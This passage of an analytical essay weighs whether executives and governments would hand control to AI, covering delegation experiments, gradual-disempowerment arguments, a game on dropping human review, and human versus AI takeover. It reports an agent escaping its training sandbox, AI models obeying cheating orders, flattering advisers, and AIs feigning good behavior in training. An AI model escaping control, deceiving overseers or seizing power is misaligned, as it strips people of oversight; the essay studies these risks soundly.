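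The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so some of the 85% who chose another setting may have wanted only a little cheating. The most anyone could earn from the rolls was 60 cents. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people. The machine itself seems to have mattered less than the chance to set a goal without saying how to reach it.

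A founder has the same chance when telling an AI system to maximize profit without asking how. This gives people who want results but not responsibility an extra reason to delegate. But after both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time, and this preference was strongest among the honest ones. If the same is true of executives, those who delegate most eagerly may be less honest than average.

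None of these experiments included people who run large companies or governments. Such people are used to relying on deputies, so they may delegate to AI more readily than students do. But many have spent years refusing to let anyone else have the final say.

### What executives and governments have done

In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be shameful for him if OpenAI weren't the first large company with an AI chief executive. He seems willing to hand over the job, but he might keep much of his control if he stayed on the board, because a board could dismiss an AI chief executive just as it can dismiss a human one.

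Albania's government has gone further in giving AI a formal title. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, and argued that it would keep corruption out of government contracts. A decree made Rama himself responsible for the system, so he had delegated power to it, at least formally, but could take it back. His reason for choosing it also fits the prediction about distrusted subordinates, though he was worried about bribery rather than rivalry.

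Public examples may understate how much powerful people use AI. In an experiment in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants let a language model make about 41% of their decisions when the other players couldn't tell. They also expected others to do the same. An executive who wants credit for good judgment also has a reason to keep quiet about consulting AI.

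Altman said on 18 November 2026 that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to give AI control, and that control could pass to it by accident or by design (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). InternetUA reports that he also said people in Silicon Valley are increasingly discussing AI gradually taking over decisions in large industries and institutions.

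On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

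They also argued that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", even if its aims were perfectly aligned with ours (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to delegate and rely on a veto, because a person who can't tell a brilliant decision from a disastrous one doesn't know when to veto.

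The statement is weak evidence about Altman and Brockman's own motives, because someone who wants to protect the public, someone who loves being in charge and someone who is afraid of AI could all sign it. It rules out surrendering humanity's control but doesn't specify which people should have that control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains the statement, does say that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but that is a convenient belief for a company to hold about its own industry.

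OpenAI also makes money when people delegate to its systems, so it has a reason to encourage delegation and to reassure customers that they won't end up handing over control. Landymore (2026) mocked Altman in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for worrying about progress that his own company was driving.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than words. In September an OpenAI agent broke out of the restricted environment where it was training. OpenAI says it then temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He added that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.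 These delays suggest that both companies will give up something to keep control. But a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than never building superintelligence, and nobody can know whether they would make the larger one until they have to choose.

### Power with fewer people to persuade

A leader who replaces staff with AI may need less consent from other people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Hadshar argues that leaders of projects this large have always had to convince many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. People who aren't convinced can resign, strike, warn the public or do the job badly. An AI workforce would do none of these things unless someone had designed it to refuse.

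In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people paid to comply with others' instructions obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. AI models obeyed about 60% of them in a task about reporting taxable income and about 95% in the die-roll task. Adding a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating to the end of the instructions reduced cheating more than general reminders to be honest. The models in the study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

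Copies of an AI system also tend to make the same choice. Suppose a ruler gives an illegal order that requires ten officials, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. With 100 officials, it is about 0.003%. But if the ruler uses copies of one AI system that has a 90% chance of obeying, the chance that all the copies obey stays close to 90% however many the order requires.

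Real officials watch one another and may all give in to the same threat, so human staff offer less protection than this calculation suggests. Using copies of the same AI system could also help, because a system that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them everywhere, and the ruler couldn't find a more obedient copy. That protection would depend largely on who could retrain the system.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, broadens the argument that AI labor would weaken governments' reason to look after their citizens. He thinks economic and political elites as a whole could stop needing other people, even for military strength. He describes this as unlikely but catastrophic, and thinks the question of who controls the people who control AI deserves as much attention as whether people can control AI at all.

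Most powerful people have good reason to oppose extreme concentration of power, because they would probably lose. Suppose 100 people are equally powerful and a struggle would leave one of them with everything. Each would have a 1% chance of ending up with 100 times as much power and a 99% chance of ending up with none. Someone who valued 100 times the power 100 times as much would break even on average, but only if the struggle destroyed nothing. Anyone who valued it less than that should prefer to keep what they have. Hadshar also thinks that preventing extreme concentration is in most powerful people's interest, because they might otherwise lose out to rivals.

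The exceptions are people who think their chances are much better than 1%. The head of the leading AI company might be right to think so, and others might be overconfident, especially if they reached the top by taking large risks that paid off. Everyone else would be safer if AI systems refused illegal orders from anyone, including their owners. A billionaire could accept that rule and still delegate almost everything to AI, but would want proof that rivals' systems followed it too.

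## Whether competition would take decisions out of their hands

An owner who insists on the final say may still lose it in practice if companies that leave everything to AI do better. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could gradually lose control of their economies, governments and cultures in this way, without any AI system plotting to take it. If they are right, competitors' actions may matter more than what powerful people want.

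### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues take the worry that AI labor would weaken governments' reason to look after their citizens and extend it to the economy and culture. They argue that voters and customers would still push institutions to serve people, but institutions would no longer need human work and thinking, and those that kept relying on them would lose to competitors.

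*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how competition might take decisions out of people's hands. In its scenario, the first people to adopt AI gain power. A financial firm's AI outperforms human traders, politicians win elections on AI advice, and their competitors have to copy them. Later, a board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. Officials no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. Trouble in one area then spreads to others, since rich companies influence governments and AI-made media can change what voters want.

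Job losses alone would leave founders more powerful than before. Founders would lose control only once the board could not afford to disagree with its AI. The chair could still vote against the AI's advice, and the vote would still count, but each such vote would lose the company money. The board would keep its formal authority but lose its real influence, without anyone deciding to give it up.

How much an owner would lose by keeping people in charge depends on the kind of competition. Suppose companies that keep people in charge make up 90% of the economy and grow by 5% a year, while those that let AI decide grow by 15%. The second group would catch up in about 24 years. By then the first group's share of the economy would have fallen to half, but its companies would be more than three times as large as when they started. A founder with no outside shareholders could accept that, but a chief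 executive whose shareholders wanted 15% growth could not, and neither could a general who lost a war by keeping people in control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A company chair who has followed an AI's advice for ten years, for example, may still be able to dismiss the AI, as long as someone there remembers how to run the company.

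### Why the people at the top might keep control

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute, published rough notes on this argument after spending a couple of days on it (*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). He accepts that most people could lose power this way. But he finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if developers solve alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue what the people they serve intend.

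Owners would still have their capital, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems do earn wages, developers can easily run more of them, and competition among them may push those wages down to the cost of their computing power, leaving the systems nothing to save. If wages stayed above that level, Davidson thinks governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50%. He also sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own property. An owner can compete by telling an AI to make as much money as possible, never checking its work, and keeping the proceeds.

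Leaders could also find out where events were heading. Anyone who had solved alignment could build an honest AI adviser, and Davidson expects presidents and chief executives to want one. Since the change would be gradual, they would have time to act on its warnings.

Not many of them would have to agree, either. Davidson thinks a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish the others for cheating. Governments can regulate companies, and AI could help with negotiations. In the worst case, he suggests, leaders could wait in a bunker while their AI systems fought, then take charge of whatever those systems had won.

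Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He did not base this figure on a model. Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, likewise told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that AI could gradually concentrate power in a small elite. By contrast, Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats people losing control as the baseline even if AI systems do what their users want.

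Kulveit and some of his co-authors replied to Davidson that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but after full automation everyone would be like pensioners, who may starve if they lose their pensions. Billionaires already live on their capital, so automation would change less for them, though they too would depend on a state that no longer needed anybody's work.

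Kulveit also doubts that formal power keeps turning into real power. Britain's tax office still collects money in the name of a king, but the king has very little say in how much it collects or who spends it. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power through gradual drift. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way peacefully with those examples in mind, so owners who lost control as kings did would notice.

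Another disagreement is over whom the AI systems would serve. Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it. A government's AI might be loyal to the state as a whole, in which case officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it were loyal to the president, that would amount to dictatorship, and other people would fight it. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee losing control and change the system's goals. Kulveit's point seems stronger for a hired chief executive than for a founder. An AI that put SpaceX first might conclude that the company needed a new chief executive, but it couldn't replace Musk without his consent.

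Some leaders might also knowingly agree to give up control later. One co-author imagines them accepting a deal like "I'll be rich and powerful for the next hundred years", after which the AI does as it pleases. An owner who expects to be dead by then gives up little. But each such deal puts pressure on other owners to make one too, because even a patient owner needs enough power now to keep any for later.

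### The opposing case at its strongest

After giving his objections, Davidson tried to build the most convincing story in which everyone does lose power. The story has about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller ones adapting their products, and rival AI programs in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East. The AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either. They spend much of what they produce on aims of their own that are worthless to people, but anyone who wants to compete has to use them.

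Using them could still be the sensible choice for each owner. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year. A more powerful AI system would produce $200 billion and use 99% of it for its own ends, leaving the owner $2 billion. The owner would double their income and move ahead of more cautious rivals. If every owner did the same, people would control 1% of what the economy produced.

In Davidson's story, people's beliefs then shift to excuse what they are already doing. They start to think that an AI has as much right as anyone to use resources as it likes, that AI systems are worthy successors to humanity, or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discusses a similar possibility in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. He explains how incentives for growth shape culture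 and why alignment may become unpopular.

The same shift would weaken Davidson's point about truthful advisers. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering systems that make the companies look bad. One of his critics observed that even now, leaders who could have good advisers regularly choose bad ones.

Coordination fails in this story for ordinary reasons. Hundreds of people would have to agree instead of dozens, and some of them hate each other too much to accept a deal that would help both sides. The people involved don't expect to die, so they have little selfish reason to stop. They also can't check one another's promises. One country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep an agreement, but the other country won't allow this because the inspecting AI might send its secrets home.

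Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Culture often changes radically because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. A critic replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die. Davidson also thinks companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for their own use, whatever they sold to customers.

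### Two firms and a human reviewer

A simple game shows when Davidson's few dozen people could keep to a deal. Suppose two AI firms each make $10 billion a year in profit while people review every important decision their systems make. If one firm drops the review, it works faster and takes customers from the other, so its profit rises to $14 billion and its rival's falls to $3 billion. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and expensive mistakes cut their profits to $6 billion each.

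Each firm earns more without the review, whatever its rival does. It earns $14 billion a year instead of $10 billion if the rival keeps the review, and $6 billion instead of $3 billion if the rival drops it. So both drop it, and each earns $4 billion a year less than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race to save in Maresca's model.

The outcome can change if the firms play the game every year. Each firm can promise to keep the review as long as the other does, and to drop it forever after a breach. Let d be the weight a firm puts on next year's profit relative to this year's. Keeping the promise brings in 10 every year, which is worth 10/(1 − d). Breaking it brings in 14 this year and 6 in every later year, which is worth 14 + 6d/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as profitable as breaking it if d is at least one half.

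A firm with d = 0.9 would pass that test easily. Cheating would pay only if the firm could hide the breach for at least seven years. But the threat works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose a year without review might give the cheater a permanent lead, letting the cheater keep earning $14 billion a year. With d = 0.9, cheating pays if the chance of such a lead is above 44%. Few ordinary industries offer a chance close to that, but AI that speeds up its own development might.

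Regulation could also keep the review in place. A fine of more than $4 billion a year would outweigh the gain from dropping the review, but the fine would have to exceed $16 billion if inspectors caught only one breach in four. It would also have to apply to both firms, which is difficult if one is American and the other Chinese.

So far the owners have cared only about profit. Now suppose each also values control of their firm at $100 billion. An owner who drops the review has a 10% chance each year of permanently losing control to their own AI. An owner who keeps it while the rival drops it has a 15% chance of losing the firm to the rival. If both drop it, the firms stay evenly matched and neither owner can take over the other's firm. The table shows what a year is worth to one owner, in billions of dollars.

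| What the owner cares about | Both keep review | Only the rival keeps it | Only this owner keeps it | Neither keeps it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | 10 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Profit and control of their own firm | 10 | 4 | −12 | −4 |
| Profit, control of their own firm and control of the rival's | 10 | 19 | −12 | −4 |

An owner in the middle row does best by keeping the review if the rival keeps it (10 against 4) and by dropping it if the rival drops it (−4 against −12). Two such owners could cooperate without threats or fines if each trusted the other to keep the review. Without that trust, both could drop it out of fear that the other will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, owners who read that their rivals are bound to hand everything to AI could make that forecast come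 true by doing the same.

In the bottom row, the owner values the rival's firm as highly as their own, so the 15% chance of taking it over adds 15 to the second column. Dropping the review is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Two owners like this face the prisoner's dilemma again, and the outcome is worse than if they had cared only about money.

So the love of control can slow the hand-over among owners who mainly want nobody else to run their company, and speed it up among those who want to run everybody's. In the experiments on decision rights, dislike of interference was generally the stronger motive, which would put most people in the middle row, but founders who spent decades buying out or crushing competitors may not be like most people. The love of control would also slow the hand-over less if an AI that escaped from one firm could take over both, because keeping the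 review wouldn't protect a careful owner from a careless rival's system.

Even two owners in the middle row would have to agree on terms. One of Kulveit's co-authors notes that there is usually no clearly correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. The leading firm will want to freeze things as they are, while the one behind will want to catch up first. Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits on AI would face this problem as well as the problem of checking compliance.

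### Which kind of control owners would hold on to

In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI system not to ruin them, though it could if it chose to. They hand over decisions when the system in practice settles what happens, even if a person still approves it. He compares the second case to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

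Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect, though not confidently, that most powerful people in charge of AI programs will trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. A company might let AI systems run their own data centers and design their successors before it knew whether the systems were safe. The same company might also require people to approve every order long after their approval did nothing but cause delays.

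Love of control would help to explain this pattern. An owner who enjoys command would want to keep signing orders, because it feels like being in charge. Letting AI handle security or research brings an advantage over rivals and doesn't feel like giving anything up, since the systems still obey. The owner might therefore resist handing over decisions but hardly notice how much they had come to trust the systems, although that trust is more dangerous than handing over decisions if the systems turn out to be misaligned.

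One reader objected that this sort of trust is hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had handed power to them. The reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether several competing AI systems check one another.

Jedlička argues more broadly that predictions of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it. People who feel they are losing their freedom tend to push back by forming movements, passing laws and starting conflicts. Owners who strongly dislike interference are probably among the most likely to resist, and they have the money to do it. That makes a smooth, unnoticed loss of control less plausible, but Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. He expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause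 serious disruption before the technology arrives.

### Whether human control would be better

The discussion so far has treated loss of control as bad, at least for the people who lose it, but it might not be bad for everyone else. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a world seized by an AI system with one seized by a person or small group using AI, and tentatively concludes that the AI takeover would be less bad. Forethought labels the essay a rough research note.

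He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can watch them far more closely than anyone can watch a child. Today's systems already seem nicer to him than most people. They are also less likely to want revenge or to enjoy hurting somebody, and a system clever enough to seize the world should make fewer stupid mistakes after doing so.

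But we should compare the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, and these are selected groups, like the people on rich lists. Suppose we score values so that higher is better. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 because we know much less about how they will turn out. Both follow a bell curve, and any person or AI system that scores below −2 seizes power if they can. The people who seize power then average about −2.4, and the AI systems that seize power average about −3.6, even though AI systems as a whole have a better average than people.

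Davidson draws a graph of this kind and then gives reasons to doubt it. Whether an AI seizes power may depend more on its respect for rules than on its goals, so a system could break the rules and still have good goals. People also vary widely, and those willing to take over the world are more likely to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. But he admits that more of future systems' training will go toward getting tasks done and less toward being kind, which could leave them with goals of no value to people.

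Readers of the version on the forum LessWrong disputed almost every step of the argument. Some said the conclusion holds only if alignment is easy. If it is hard, they argued, a capable AI would behave well in training whatever its real goals were, because good behavior is rewarded, so its kindness would not be evidence of those goals. Others thought an AI takeover far more likely than a human one to kill everyone. They argued that nearly all human ambitions, including the wish to be feared, require other people, and that a bad regime may still fall as long as people survive. A critic replied that past conquerors spared people because they needed them, and that a dictator with AI servants, soldiers and companions might not need anyone. One reader finished the essay believing that its arguments favored human takeover.

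Nobody has evidence that could settle this, since no person or machine has ever held such power. The dispute shows that taking decisions away from billionaires wouldn't necessarily leave the public worse off, because that depends on the alternative. Many people might prefer rule by an AI to rule by one founder with an obedient AI and no rivals, but most probably wouldn't prefer it to a working democracy.

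*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should aim to give AI most high-stakes decisions, because AI systems could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and could change their values in response to good arguments. Before such a handoff, the blogger wants strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are coherent, and have already done well at something smaller, such as running a company.

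An obvious objection is that this would take away people's say in their own future. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could keep control of the resources near Earth, and that the default future might exclude far more beings, including conscious digital ones. That reply may appeal to someone who cares mostly about outcomes, but it gives no reason to agree to an owner who values deciding for its own sake, and little reason to a citizen who thinks people have a right to govern themselves even if they do it badly.

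A more cautious option is to delegate only what is urgent. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* would have AI systems deal with the dangers of powerful AI while people keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern Earth. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that people should keep their own decision-making institutions because AI systems might hand power back, for instance if they found they couldn't make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. A founder who followed this advice would have to pay, possibly for decades, for staff who could run the company without AI, while competitors saved that money.
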